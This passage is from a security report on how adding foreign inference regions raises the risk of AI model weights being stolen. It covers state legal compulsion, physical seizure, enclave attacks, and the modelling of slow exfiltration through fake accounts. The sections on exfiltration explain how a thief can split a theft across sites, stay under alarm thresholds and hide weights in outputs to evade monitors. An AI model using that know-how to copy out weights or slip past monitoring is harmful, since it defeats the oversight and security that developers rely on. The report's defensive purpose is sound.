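A data center's staff are subject to the law of the country where it is located. *Legal compulsion* is a state's power to order a company or its staff to hand over data, keys or access, sometimes in secret. If a government uses this power to get a full set of weights, the owner has lost control of them, which counts as theft under this report's definition even if the order was lawful.

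The earlier example of a duplicate site gave each host country its own hazard, separate from any flaw in shared software. The argument for this is that the state can order people at the site to act, can keep the order secret, controls the territory, and doesn't have to defeat the owner's remote defenses first. A developer can respond by encrypting the weights, holding the decryption keys in another country, and placing its own staff at the site.

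### Orders to companies and their staff

China has one of the broadest published intelligence laws. Under Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), every organization and citizen must support and assist the state's intelligence work. Articles 14, 16 and 17 let intelligence agencies require that help, enter restricted places, examine and take files or objects, and requisition buildings. Anyone who obstructs them risks dismissal, up to fifteen days' detention or prosecution. The agencies must act lawfully, and people may report abuses, but the law doesn't require a court to approve a request beforehand. According to the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, the law codified existing practice, so a state's actual powers can be older and wider than its statutes.

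Few developers outside China would store their weights there. But Article 10 of China's National Intelligence Law lets the country's intelligence agencies work abroad as well as at home, and Chinese companies and citizens work in data centers in many countries.

Britain's equivalent is the technical capability notice, under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. With a judicial commissioner's approval, the Home Secretary can order a communications company to maintain the ability to carry out warrants, which can include the ability to remove encryption that the company itself applied. The authorities still need a warrant to obtain any data. The government can serve a notice on a company outside Britain and require work outside Britain.

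In early 2025 the press reported that Apple had received such a notice over an optional feature that encrypts customers' cloud backups so that Apple can't read them. Apple withdrew the feature from British customers that February instead of building a way in. In August the US director of national intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, and in October the press reported a new notice limited to British users. The case concerned customers' files, and whether a notice could be used to obtain model weights is untested. But it shows that a state can press a company to change its design when the company has no key to hand over.

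Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a cloud provider subject to US jurisdiction must produce customer data it controls in response to a valid order, even if the data is stored outside the United States. Both American and German courts can therefore reach customer data in an American provider's Frankfurt data center.

| Power | Whom or what it reaches | What exposes a developer to it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese duty to assist intelligence work | Chinese organizations and citizens | Relying on one of them at any site |
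| Chinese powers of entry and requisition | Premises in China | Opening a site there |
| British technical capability notice | Communications companies serving Britain | Having British customers |
| US order for stored data | Cloud companies under US jurisdiction | Using an American cloud anywhere |

Only the powers of entry and requisition depend on having a building in the country. A developer that sells in Britain through an American cloud is exposed to British and American orders even before it opens a London site. The site makes an order easier to enforce, because the police can then arrest the company's staff and seize its equipment.

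Encryption limits what a host government can get by giving orders to local staff. If nobody in the country can obtain the key, a technician who obeys can hand over only an encrypted disk. The government then has to pressure the company itself, with fines, a threat to its license or the arrest of a local manager. A developer might well leave the country rather than give up its weights.

The developer's own employees are more likely than contractors to refuse an order and call head office. But they are also in the country, and some may be citizens with families there. The two-person rule gives little protection if the same police can pressure both people, so one of them should be in another country.

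### Secret orders

China, Britain and the United States can all forbid a company that receives a government demand to disclose it. Article 29 of the Chinese intelligence law punishes leaks about intelligence work, and Article 8 of the *Counter-Espionage Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2023)* (2023) requires confidentiality from everyone who assists counter-espionage. In Britain, a company may not disclose a technical capability notice without the Home Secretary's permission. In the United States, a court can order a provider not to tell its customer about a demand for data.

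In the American case, the customer could be an AI developer and the provider the cloud company that holds its weights. If the government serves the order on the cloud company, the developer may not learn of it. If the weights are encrypted with keys that only the developer controls, the cloud company can't comply without the developer's knowledge.

Secrecy matters because most of the developer's defenses work only after it knows that something is wrong. It can tell its key service to stop releasing keys to the site, and it can set up servers to erase the weights from memory after an hour without contact with that service. A police raid that cuts the power and the network triggers both defenses, but a secret operation triggers neither if everything stays running while local staff, under orders to say nothing, let agents work on the machines.

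Having the developer's own staff on site makes it harder for the host state to access servers secretly, because it has to silence everyone on the rota or keep them away without making head office suspicious. Remote cameras and alarms that report an opened server case also help, as long as the people on site can't switch them off.

Even the British demand to Apple became public within weeks, and the tribunal that heard Apple's complaint refused to keep the basic facts of the case secret. A large company in a country with a free press may be hard to silence. But outsiders never hear of the orders that stay secret, so this one case can't show how often secrecy fails.

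### Control of the ground

A government can take control of a building without help from anyone inside. Police in every country can seize property, and Article 17 of China's National Intelligence Law also lets agents install equipment in the places they use. RAND lists a military takeover as a possible attack on model weights.

Data centers in the Gulf have recently come under physical attack. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drone attacks caused structural damage and cut power at three Amazon data centers, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that Iran targeted two sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and that debris from a downed drone damaged the third, in Bahrain.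 Iranian state media claimed that the Bahrain site was also a target. Iran later threatened a $30 billion Stargate data center in the UAE but didn't attack it.

Neither account reports a theft. The attacks are evidence that hostile states treat these buildings as targets, and that one conflict can hit sites in two countries on the same day, so sites in the same region share this risk. A damaged site may also be easier to steal from, because its cameras may be dead, emergency crews come and go, and workers have to remove broken servers. If the decryption keys exist only abroad and in the memory of running chips, the wreckage contains only encrypted files.

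Weights can also be stolen by stealth in peacetime. Many companies rent space in *colocation* buildings, where several tenants keep their servers under one roof. According to an article reposted on Drudge Retort, colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centers worldwide but only about a fifth of computing capacity, which suggests that most of these buildings are fairly small. A developer setting up a small inference region near its customers is therefore more likely to use colocation than one building a huge training site.

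The article warns that an American company's racks could stand inches from those of a Chinese tenant, which China's intelligence law obliges to assist the state. Short-term local contractors constantly swap servers, and a contractor or tenant with regular access could plant a device or install an altered component. The article cites no case in which weights were lost this way. A developer can reduce the risk by renting a whole building or having its own employees accompany every contractor.

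Deliveries can also bring in altered parts. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the US government map the supply chains of AI data centers and discourage buying components from China.

American security guidance has started with what sites have in common. In 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes widely used security standards, published a draft on AI data centers. According to Mondaq (2026), the draft covers access, management, computation and storage, and leaves the building, site perimeter, supply chain and staff to a related initiative. Most of the differences between a new site and existing ones are in the areas left to that initiative.

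### Weights in a running machine

Someone with physical access to a server can reach the weights without getting through the logins, network controls and monitoring that a remote attacker faces. Encryption removes most of this risk for stored files, but Anthropic's white paper on confidential inference explains that the weights have to be fully decrypted when the model runs, because methods of computing on encrypted weights are still too immature for large models.

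*Confidential computing* is meant to protect model weights while they are in use. The chip sets aside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area whose memory even the machine's operating system can't read. According to Irregular, it also shuts out the cloud company's administrators. The chip sends the developer's key service a signed attestation before the service releases a decryption key. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a separation of roles in which a cloud provider runs the chip, the chip's manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data. A developer can then use a building it doesn't fully trust, as long as it trusts the chip.

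In 2025 researchers published several attacks on these protections, all of which require physical access to the machine. Keys stolen from one machine can undermine trust in others, because a key service that relies on signed statements can't easily tell when a statement was signed with a stolen key. SecurityWeek reports that the most recent attack, TEE.fail, also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips.

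The manufacturers replied that their products are not designed to withstand such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) did not change the company's earlier position. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD said it had no plans to provide mitigations. It also reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research. The researchers suggested software countermeasures but expected them to be expensive.

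These replies seem inconsistent with how companies describe the technology. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) quotes Nvidia's claim that its version protects against cloud providers and "anyone with physical access to the servers". Moore, a security specialist interviewed for the article, was surprised that Intel and AMD could exclude physical access "when it's the entire point". Meta replied that WhatsApp has extra protections that would stop an attacker from impersonating its servers, but according to the article, it didn't dispute that secrets could still leak from a machine under attack.

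A host government has more of what such an attack needs than anyone else, including access to the building, time and skilled staff. Cameras and an escort may be enough to make up for the chips' limits when the threat is an ordinary contractor, but when it is the state that controls the site, the developer relies on chips whose makers don't promise protection in that situation.

### How a local breach becomes a shared one

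Stolen attestation keys are a risk even to a developer that chooses carefully where to keep each model. Suppose a developer keeps its most capable model at three well-guarded sites and serves smaller models from nine others. Suppose also that the yearly chance of someone stealing an attestation key is 0.05% at each guarded site and 0.4% at each of the others (both figures are invented). The thief would also need the encrypted file, which we assume they get by other means.

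If the key service releases the key for the top model only to machines at the three guarded sites, the hazard from stolen attestation keys is 0.15% a year. If it accepts a valid attestation from any of the twelve sites, the hazard is

3 × 0.05% + 9 × 0.4% = 3.75%

That is 25 times as high, although the top model has never been at the other nine sites. Someone who breaks into one badly guarded building can now get around the defenses of every building.

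The result would be worse if the service accepted any genuine chip of the right type. A thief could then use a key from a machine that the developer has never owned. Closing sites wouldn't reduce this risk, because it comes entirely from the shared layer.

The developer can prevent much of this by changing the key service. The service can refuse requests from any machine not on the developer's list, use a separate key for each model, and release each key only to the sites that are supposed to run that model. A request from an unexpected place would then fail and raise an alarm. These changes don't help if the stolen key belongs to a machine that is supposed to hold the top model, so the guards at those few sites still matter.

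### How much hazard a country adds

Two numbers give a rough estimate of a host government's contribution. Let w be the chance that it decides in a given year to take the weights, and s the chance that it succeeds if it tries. The country's hazard is then

g = w × s

Technical defenses lower s, and good relations and agreements lower w. The table uses invented figures.

| Host country and location of the decryption keys | w | s | Hazard a year |
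|---|---|---|---|
| Close ally, keys at the site | 0.05% | 90% | 0.045% |
| Close ally, keys abroad | 0.05% | 20% | 0.01% |
| Unfriendly or unstable state, keys at the site | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Unfriendly or unstable state, keys abroad | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each site's building and staff add 0.15% to the hazard. With the keys at the sites, nine sites in the allied country add 1.4% in total, while a single site in the unfriendly state adds 1.95%. Keeping the keys abroad cuts that single site's hazard to 0.55%, which is still more than the total for three allied sites.

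The figure for w is the least reliable, because a coup or a tariff dispute could raise it within a week, which is less time than a company needs to empty a data center. If models become much more valuable, w could also rise in many countries at once.

A host country's hazard also overstates the risk that a new site adds if the government could have stolen the weights without it. A state with first-rate hackers may already have a fair chance of stealing them over the internet, so a site on its territory raises its chances only somewhat. A new site adds the most risk in a state that has police and soldiers but few good hackers, because the site gives it an opportunity it would otherwise lack.

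### Gulf agreements and data embassies

In May 2025 Donald Trump announced agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia to build AI data centers there, including a campus in Abu Dhabi planned for five gigawatts of power. The White House said the UAE had promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. That promise mainly concerns chips leaving the country, and it doesn't settle what Emirati authorities may do inside a data center where an American model runs.

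A *data embassy* uses a treaty to limit the host country's authority over data stored on its territory. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of important state records in a data center in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's authorities may not enter the premises without Estonia's consent. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025, would extend the idea to commercial computing. Agreements between governments would place certain data centers on Saudi soil, or the data of certain customers, under the law of a foreign state.

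On paper, an arrangement like this would address the premise about orders, since local courts and police would have no authority over the weights. It lowers w in the formula because a government that broke the treaty would damage its relations with the other state and its reputation with investors. It does not change s, because soldiers could still enter the site, and a treaty gives the owner grounds for complaint after a theft but no way to make the weights secret again. Estonia also has less to lose than the owner of the weights if its host breaks the treaty, since its records in Luxembourg are backups kept mainly in case of a disaster at home.

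A treaty with the host country does not bind anyone else, so drones from a neighboring country, bribed technicians and spies from third states remain as dangerous as before.

### What the United States requires of weights abroad

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies could have stored such weights abroad only under strict security conditions, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The rule exempted models with published weights, as well as closed models weaker than the best open-weight models.

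The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The rule remained legally in effect for another year and a half. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit agency, confirmed in May 2026 that the rule was still in effect while the government acted as though it had already repealed it.

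On 19 November 2026, a new rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed the separate export category for model weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It also removed the old rule's ranking of countries and its program for approving trusted data centers (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). An American developer that wants to run its model in a new country therefore no longer faces a general license requirement written for weights, or the security conditions that came with it.

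The new rule covers chips and the customers who use them. BIS (2026) aims to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. A supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide more than the equivalent of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the requirement also applies to data center operators, including American companies.

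Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a license, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports every month, so it is easier to open a cloud region in Singapore with an American company than with a local one. But neither the license requirement nor the exemption sets a standard for guarding the weights once the servers are running.

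The government can still act against a particular model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. The department was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic switched the models off for all customers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

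The department withdrew the order on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic had promised to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and address them, and to contribute to standards for later models. The order covered use of the models rather than the location of their weights, but a similar one could leave a foreign site without the local engineers who run it. A developer that expands abroad therefore has to plan for sudden orders from its own government as well as the host's.

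### A data center built to protect the weights

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a different kind of site, designed to reach SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was out of reach, but it now says companies could build such a center with proven technology.

The design divides the building's systems into strictly separate parts and connects them through *data diodes*, which let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would build the critical components with as few features as possible and use mathematical proofs to check that they behave as intended. RAND recommends that companies and governments start with detailed designs and prototypes.

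In operation, the design would mainly restrict what customers and engineers can do. RAND says that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. A model with limited connections would be a poor fit for an assistant that browses the web or works in a customer's files. If technicians can rarely enter, failed servers would stay out of service longer, so the operator would need more spare machines to serve the same number of customers.

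If a site's software doesn't accept updates, a hacker who takes over the developer's central deployment tools can't use them to change it, so the site depends much less on the shared layer. But the developer can't quickly fix a newly discovered flaw either, so the proofs have to be done before the software is deployed.

RAND recommends these centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They wouldn't replace a commercial network of twelve regions. Restricting who enters a building works only where the owner can rely on the local authorities.

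### Reasons to serve from abroad anyway

Companies have good reasons to accept some of these risks. Brookings notes that a model answers faster and uses less network capacity when it runs near its users. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a data center 10,000 kilometers away adds at least a tenth of a second to each exchange. People may notice that delay in a spoken conversation, but it is only about 1% of the wait for an answer that takes ten seconds to write. An automated task that sends fifty requests one after another loses at least five seconds.

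Local data rules can be a stronger reason to open a site in a country, because they apply however quickly a remote site could respond. Some countries require certain records, such as health or government data, to stay inside their borders. The rules apply to the customer's data, but a model needs its weights in the same place as that data to produce an answer. A developer may therefore have to keep a full set of weights in the country or stay out of that market. One regional site can serve several countries if their rules allow data to move between them, as they generally do within the European Union.

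Constraints at home also push developers to build abroad. New data centers in the United States can wait years for power and permits, and Brookings reports that some states and counties are considering or already imposing moratoriums on construction. Other countries offer cheap energy, fast approval and subsidies. But a country that hosts a large share of a developer's capacity gains leverage over the developer, since moving the machines elsewhere would be slow and expensive.

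There is also a political case for sites abroad. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that democracies need to stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI, and uses a financial model of data centers to work out how governments can attract them. Customers in allied countries may also be reluctant to depend on a service that runs entirely under American law, particularly after the order to Anthropic in June 2026 cut off foreign users overnight. A site in their own country wouldn't prevent another order like it, but it would bring jobs and some influence over how the service runs.

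Brookings, whose project has funding from Google's charitable arm, doesn't think any of these risks rules out foreign sites, but it does ask which work belongs in which country and under what conditions. A hospital chatbot that has to keep patient data in the country could run on a smaller model there. A research tool that takes minutes to answer could run on the developer's best model at home, because an extra tenth of a second makes no difference.

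## Slow theft through many sites and limits on outgoing data

A thief who has broken into the servers still has to get terabytes out of them, which takes time. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt suggested that AI companies cap the total data their servers can send out. With a low enough cap, even an attacker in full control of the servers couldn't get the weights out. But if a company sets a separate cap for each site, a thief with access to twelve sites can take a different twelfth of the weights from each. Adding sites therefore raises the risk of theft even if no site is easier to break into than before.

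### How long a theft takes

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model a thief who has taken over the servers that run a model and can read the decrypted weights, but can't carry a disk out of the building. The company checks that outgoing traffic looks like ordinary answers. The thief therefore opens fake customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers that go to them. The theft takes T days:

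T = (size of the weights × compression ratio) / (accounts × data per account per day × hidden share)

If the company has the same chance p of noticing on each day, the chance that the thief finishes unnoticed is

(1 − p)^T

Brown and colleagues base their figures roughly on GPT-4. They assume 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each, or 3.6 terabytes, which the thief compresses by a factor of 32. They also assume that the thief has at most 200,000 accounts, which is 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users, and can hide data in at most a tenth of each answer. The company has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day. The table applies their formula with the maximum number of accounts and the maximum share of hidden data.

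| What each account receives in a day | Days at full size | Days when compressed | Unnoticed at full size | Unnoticed when compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 | 188 | 0.2% | 83% |
| The same plus one image | 118 | 3.7 | 89% | 99.6% |
| The same plus 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 | 0.2 | 99.4% | 99.98% |

Compression matters most for a text-only service, where it makes an otherwise hopeless theft likely to succeed. The 83% is sensitive to the other assumptions, and would fall to 15% if the company had a 1% chance of noticing each day or if the thief had a tenth as many accounts. Brown and colleagues call their detection figure "highly situational".

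The thirty-twofold compression is also uncertain because the stolen copy must still be usable. The thief recovers some of the lost quality by retraining the copy after decompression. In a test with a model of 1.5 billion weights, the copy scored 48% on a general knowledge exam after about 28-fold compression, compared with 57% for the original. A model with 7 billion weights fell from 71% to 49% after only about tenfold compression, though it had much less retraining. Brown and colleagues found signs that very large models compress better, but they didn't run full tests on them.

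### Ten sites instead of one

The following extension to several sites is this report's own derivation, and its figures are invented. Suppose the compressed file is 200 gigabytes and a thief can get 2 gigabytes a day out of each site. The theft then takes 100 days through one site, or 100/K days through K sites.

Whether using more sites helps the thief go unnoticed then depends on how the company monitors its traffic. If one central monitor has a 1% chance a day of noticing the theft, however many sites it involves, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability 0.99^(100/K). This might describe a security team that can examine only a fixed number of alerts a day. If each site instead has its own monitor with an independent 1% chance a day, K monitors watch for 100/K days, so the company always has 100 chances to notice and the probability is 0.99^100.

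| Sites the thief uses | Days needed | Unnoticed, one central monitor | Unnoticed, a monitor at every site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 3 | 33 | 72% | 37% |
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 37% |
| 12 | 8 | 92% | 37% |

Monitors at separate sites follow the total-effort rule because each one adds to the chance of detection. Extra sites don't help a central monitor detect theft, and they leave it less time to do so.

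A better central monitor makes the number of sites matter more. If the monitor has a 10% chance of noticing the theft each day, a thief has a 3% chance of finishing unnoticed through 3 sites and a 42% chance through 12. Four times as many sites make an unnoticed theft fourteen times as likely. This applies to thieves who come in through the shared layer and can use every site at once. A thief who has broken into only one building still needs 100 days.

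Caps add up in the same way. If the operator in the earlier example capped each of its 600 replicas at 100 megabytes a day, a thief using all of them could take 200 gigabytes in a little over three days, compared with five and a half years through a single replica. A company therefore needs to decide how much data may leave the whole fleet in a day, then divide that amount among its sites and replicas. Its alarms also need to add up the suspicious traffic from all of them.

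### Pieces that don't fit together

A thief who takes parts of the file from different sites relies on the copies being identical. Brown and colleagues tested a defense that repeatedly transforms the weights without changing the model's answers, so pieces stolen on different days don't match. A company could use the same method to give each site its own version, but a thief can convert the pieces back to a common form. For one layer of a model, Brown and colleagues needed only tens of training steps to make the recovered piece useful. Recovering a whole model at once appeared to be much harder.

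They had more success with *forensic watermarks*, hidden marks in the weights that record when and where a copy was made. A mark in one layer survived further training, but they didn't test it against a thief trying to remove it, and heavy compression might also erase it. Unlike identical copies, watermarked copies could show which cloud partner lost the weights, though the marks don't prevent theft.

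Replacing models quickly limits the time a thief has to copy each one. If a company deletes a model from every site after 50 days, a thief who would need 100 days to copy it through one site can still finish by using three sites at once.

### The limits that RAND proposes

RAND's security levels include limits on outgoing data. At SL3, the restricted connection for researchers' own programs would send out less than a set share of the weights' size each year, for example 1%. At SL4, a limit covers every connection between the protected machines and the outside world. Hardware enforces this limit, for example through cables with limited bandwidth, because RAND doesn't trust software for critical protections at that level. RAND suggests a limit of 5% of the weights' size a year but says that the right figure needs more research.

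The SL4 limit applies to each "protected setup", which can be one machine or a whole data center, and a company can have several setups with a copy in each. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief needs to take at most a tenth of the weights' size, partly because compressed copies can work well. At 5% a year, a thief would need two years to take that tenth through one setup, eight months through three, and two months through twelve. RAND gives no total for all the setups together.

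A popular service couldn't operate under this limit. For a two-terabyte model, 5% a year is 274 megabytes a day, enough to send ten pages of text to about 9,000 people. A company with 100 million daily users would need about 11,000 setups, each with its own limit, and together they could send out three terabytes a day, more than the whole model. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about output limits. Some thought companies could use them without much harm to legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

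*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post about a paper by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, points out that a company can't set its limit on outgoing data below what its customers need to receive. According to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), ordinary text compresses much better than weights do, so a company can compress its answers and lower the limit. The paper also suggests having the most capable model only answer narrow questions from a weaker model, using very few bits, while the weaker model writes the full reply. A company could then keep its best model at a few sites with very low limits and run the weaker one everywhere else.

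### What Anthropic has introduced

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced "preliminary" controls on outgoing bandwidth from the systems that hold its weights, and called them more experimental than its other new measures. The company expects the limits eventually to be low enough that a thief who had compromised much of its systems would still struggle to get the weights out before it noticed. It said it might one day have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. Working on the limits had already led the company to map how data leaves its systems, which improved its ability to detect intrusions.

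The announcement gives no rate and doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each site, each cloud or the whole fleet. Anthropic collects security logs centrally, which would help it add up suspicious traffic, but its weights also run in its partners' clouds. The announcement's examples of controls that partners must match include audit logs and approval for access, but not bandwidth limits. The security standard also excluded state hacking groups that target Anthropic specifically, which are probably the thieves most willing to spend months on a theft. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap in 2026, Anthropic listed security first among the areas where it needs to improve quickly.

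### Alarms that respond to volume

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a thief who sends more data is probably easier to notice, and that their model ignores this. The effect can remove the advantage of using many sites. Suppose the central monitor adds up traffic from all sites, and sending ten times as much hidden data makes an alarm ten times as likely. A thief using ten sites at once then faces a 10% chance of detection each day for ten days and finishes unnoticed 35% of the time, about as often as a thief using one site.

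With separate monitors, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed can also be higher than the 37% in the table. A site's alarm may be only a hundredth as likely to go off when a tenth as much data is taken. A thief could then take 0.2 gigabytes a day from each of ten sites. The theft would still take 100 days, but each site's alarm would have only a 0.01% chance of going off each day, and the thief would finish unnoticed 90% of the time. If the alarms go off only above a fixed amount, the thief can stay just below that amount at every site. Local monitors therefore can't replace adding up the traffic from all sites centrally.

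### Normal traffic as cover

The 100 million users that Brown and colleagues consider receive about three terabytes of text a day. If 12 sites share this traffic equally, each sends out 250 gigabytes a day, and the 2 gigabytes the thief takes from each site are less than 1% of that. If, for illustration, a site's traffic typically varies by 5%, or 12.5 gigabytes, from day to day, the theft is about a sixth of the normal variation at each site. Across all 12 sites, the theft adds 24 gigabytes to a total that typically varies by 43, so it is more than three times as large relative to normal variation. It still wouldn't stand out in one day's figures, but it might over several days. Adding up the traffic helps only if the sites' traffic varies independently, and a popular new feature that raises demand everywhere could hide a theft at all of them.

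Growth in the number of customers also helps the thief. If a company can't spot fake accounts when they make up 0.2% of its users, doubling its users lets the thief run twice as many fake accounts and finish in half the time. A commenter on Greenblatt's post calculated that a leak of 128 bytes per session would take 550 months to extract a 0.64-terabyte model at 10 million sessions a month. At a billion sessions a month, it would take 5.5 months. A company that expands therefore shouldn't let its limit on suspicious traffic grow in proportion to its total traffic.

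Better checks on each answer can reduce how much data a thief can hide in it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends fixed formats for outgoing messages and a rule that every message leaving a server must match an incoming request. The thief then has to keep sending requests from outside, and the company can look for the accounts sending them. It has to look across all sites, since one person's fake accounts can connect to any of them. RAND similarly advises looking for unusual patterns across all users to detect attacks that use many fictitious customers.

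Stolen weights are much easier to hide among outgoing images, voice and video than among text, because those files are larger. Brown and colleagues suggest running the software that produces them on separate servers, so that only the core model's short outputs leave the machines that hold the weights. The limit then applies to a connection inside the company that carries little data, even if the site as a whole sends out a great deal.

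### Ways around the limit

Every site needs a copy of each new version, so some large transfers of weights are legitimate. If the copies come from one central store, only that store needs an exception to the limit on outgoing data, because the other sites never need to send weights out. If sites copy from each other, every site needs an exception that a thief could use.

A stolen disk avoids the limit on outgoing data. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, notes that weights have to leave through the internet connection only if a site's physical security is perfect. A strict limit could therefore push thieves toward removing hardware, a risk that grows with the number of buildings. For isolated networks at SL5, RAND proposes a limit of 50 gigabytes a month that also counts disks and paper documents, and would let data leave only on devices that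 hold at most a hundredth of the weights. The device rule would be hard to follow at a site that serves customers, because technicians regularly replace failed drives that may be large enough to hold a whole model.

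## The risk of adding inference regions under each model

A company that plans to add inference regions rarely knows which model of theft describes it best, so it is useful to run one fleet through all of them. Say the company serves its model from 3 sites with 1,000 nodes each and wants to grow to 12 sites of the same size. All the hazards here are invented. The shared layer has a hazard of 2% a year, each site adds 0.2% for its building, staff and host country, and each node adds 0.0001%. The node figure covers thefts that start from one machine, such as a technician selling a failed drive that holds a full, readable copy of the weights. With K sites and N nodes, the total hazard is

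H = 2% + K × 0.2% + N × 0.0001%

A thousand nodes contribute 0.1%, so each site brings 0.3%. The total is 2.9% with 3 sites and 5.6% with 12.

### The same fleet under four models

For a fair comparison, every model has the same hazard of 2.9% today. The models differ only in what they attribute that hazard to, and so in how it changes when nine more sites open.

| Model | Hazard at 3 sites | Hazard at 12 sites | Multiple | Yearly probability at 12 sites |
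|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent copies | 2.9% | 11.6% | 4.0 | 11.0% |
| Layered sum | 2.9% | 5.6% | 1.9 | 5.4% |
| Weakest link, no new site worse than the worst old one | 2.9% | 2.9% | 1.0 | 2.9% |
| Purely shared failure | 2.9% | 2.9% | 1.0 | 2.9% |

The independent-copies model divides the 2.9% among the three sites, so each new site adds nearly one percentage point. The layered sum puts 2 points in the shared layer, which doesn't grow with the number of sites. The expansion adds 2.7 points, 1.8 from the sites and 0.9 from the nodes.

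The weakest-link model and the purely shared model give the same number but imply different security spending. If thieves always go to the least protected site, a new site that is twice as easy to rob as the worst existing one doubles the hazard to 5.8%, so the company should inspect each site before it opens. If thieves only come in through the shared layer, those inspections don't reduce the risk, and the company should spend the money on the login system and the signing keys instead.

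### Changing one thing at a time

Of the four models, only the layered sum has separate terms for the things a company can change. The second software stack in the table has an invented hazard of 0.6%.

| Change to the fleet | Hazard at 3 sites | Hazard at 12 sites |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| One site has a hazard of 3% instead of 0.2% | 5.7% | 8.4% |
| Shared hazard halved to 1% | 1.9% | 4.6% |
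| Hazard of every site halved to 0.1% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Hazard of every node cut by nine-tenths | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| Second software stack | 3.5% | 6.2% |

The site at 3% represents a site in a country whose government might compel local staff to hand over the weights. It raises the hazard of the 12-site fleet from 5.6% to 8.4%. The site and its nodes contribute 3.1 percentage points, more than the shared layer and almost as much as the other eleven sites together.

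Halving the shared hazard removes one percentage point of risk however many sites there are, which is a third of the total at 3 sites but less than a fifth at 12. Cutting the hazard of the nodes removes only about a quarter of a point at 3 sites but more than a full point at 12, so good disk encryption removes four times as much risk after the expansion.

A second software stack costs 0.6 points at either size, however many sites run it.

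### What a new region adds and what it repeats

To find out which row applies, a company can list everything a planned region would depend on and mark what its existing sites already depend on. Only new dependencies add hazard, and they are common in practice. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, reports that companies have to run models on mixed hardware, rented chips and shared data centers in many places, although Nvidia's chips make up about 92% of the overall market.

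The 2% for the shared layer can be split into 0.7% for the developer's own logins, deployment tools and engineers, 0.6% for the software stack, 0.5% for the cloud provider's administration and 0.2% for the store that holds the decryption keys. The 0.2% for a site splits, as before, into 0.05% for the building, 0.1% for local staff and 0.05% for the host country. All these figures are invented too.

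| What the region depends on | Second building beside an existing site, same staff | New country, same cloud | New partner's cloud in a new country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 nodes | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Local staff | repeated | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Host country | repeated | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Key store | repeated | repeated | 0.2% |
| Cloud provider | repeated | repeated | 0.5% |
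| Software stack | repeated | repeated | 0.6% |
| **Added hazard** | **0.15%** | **0.3%** | **1.6%** |

All three would appear as one more region on a customer's map, but the partner's region adds more than ten times as much hazard as the second building. Adding nine regions like the second building would raise the fleet's risk from 2.9% to 4.3%, a factor of 1.5. Adding nine of the middle kind would raise it to 5.6%, the figure from the layered sum.

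Adding nine regions, each run by a different partner with its own stack and key store, would raise the hazard to 17.3%, six times the present level. The hazard can therefore exceed the independent-copies model's estimate, because a partner's first site brings its own version of nearly everything the old sites shared. No company would sign nine such partners at once, but many sign one. If a single partner runs all nine regions, the first adds 1.6 points and the other eight add 0.3 each, bringing the hazard to 6.9%.

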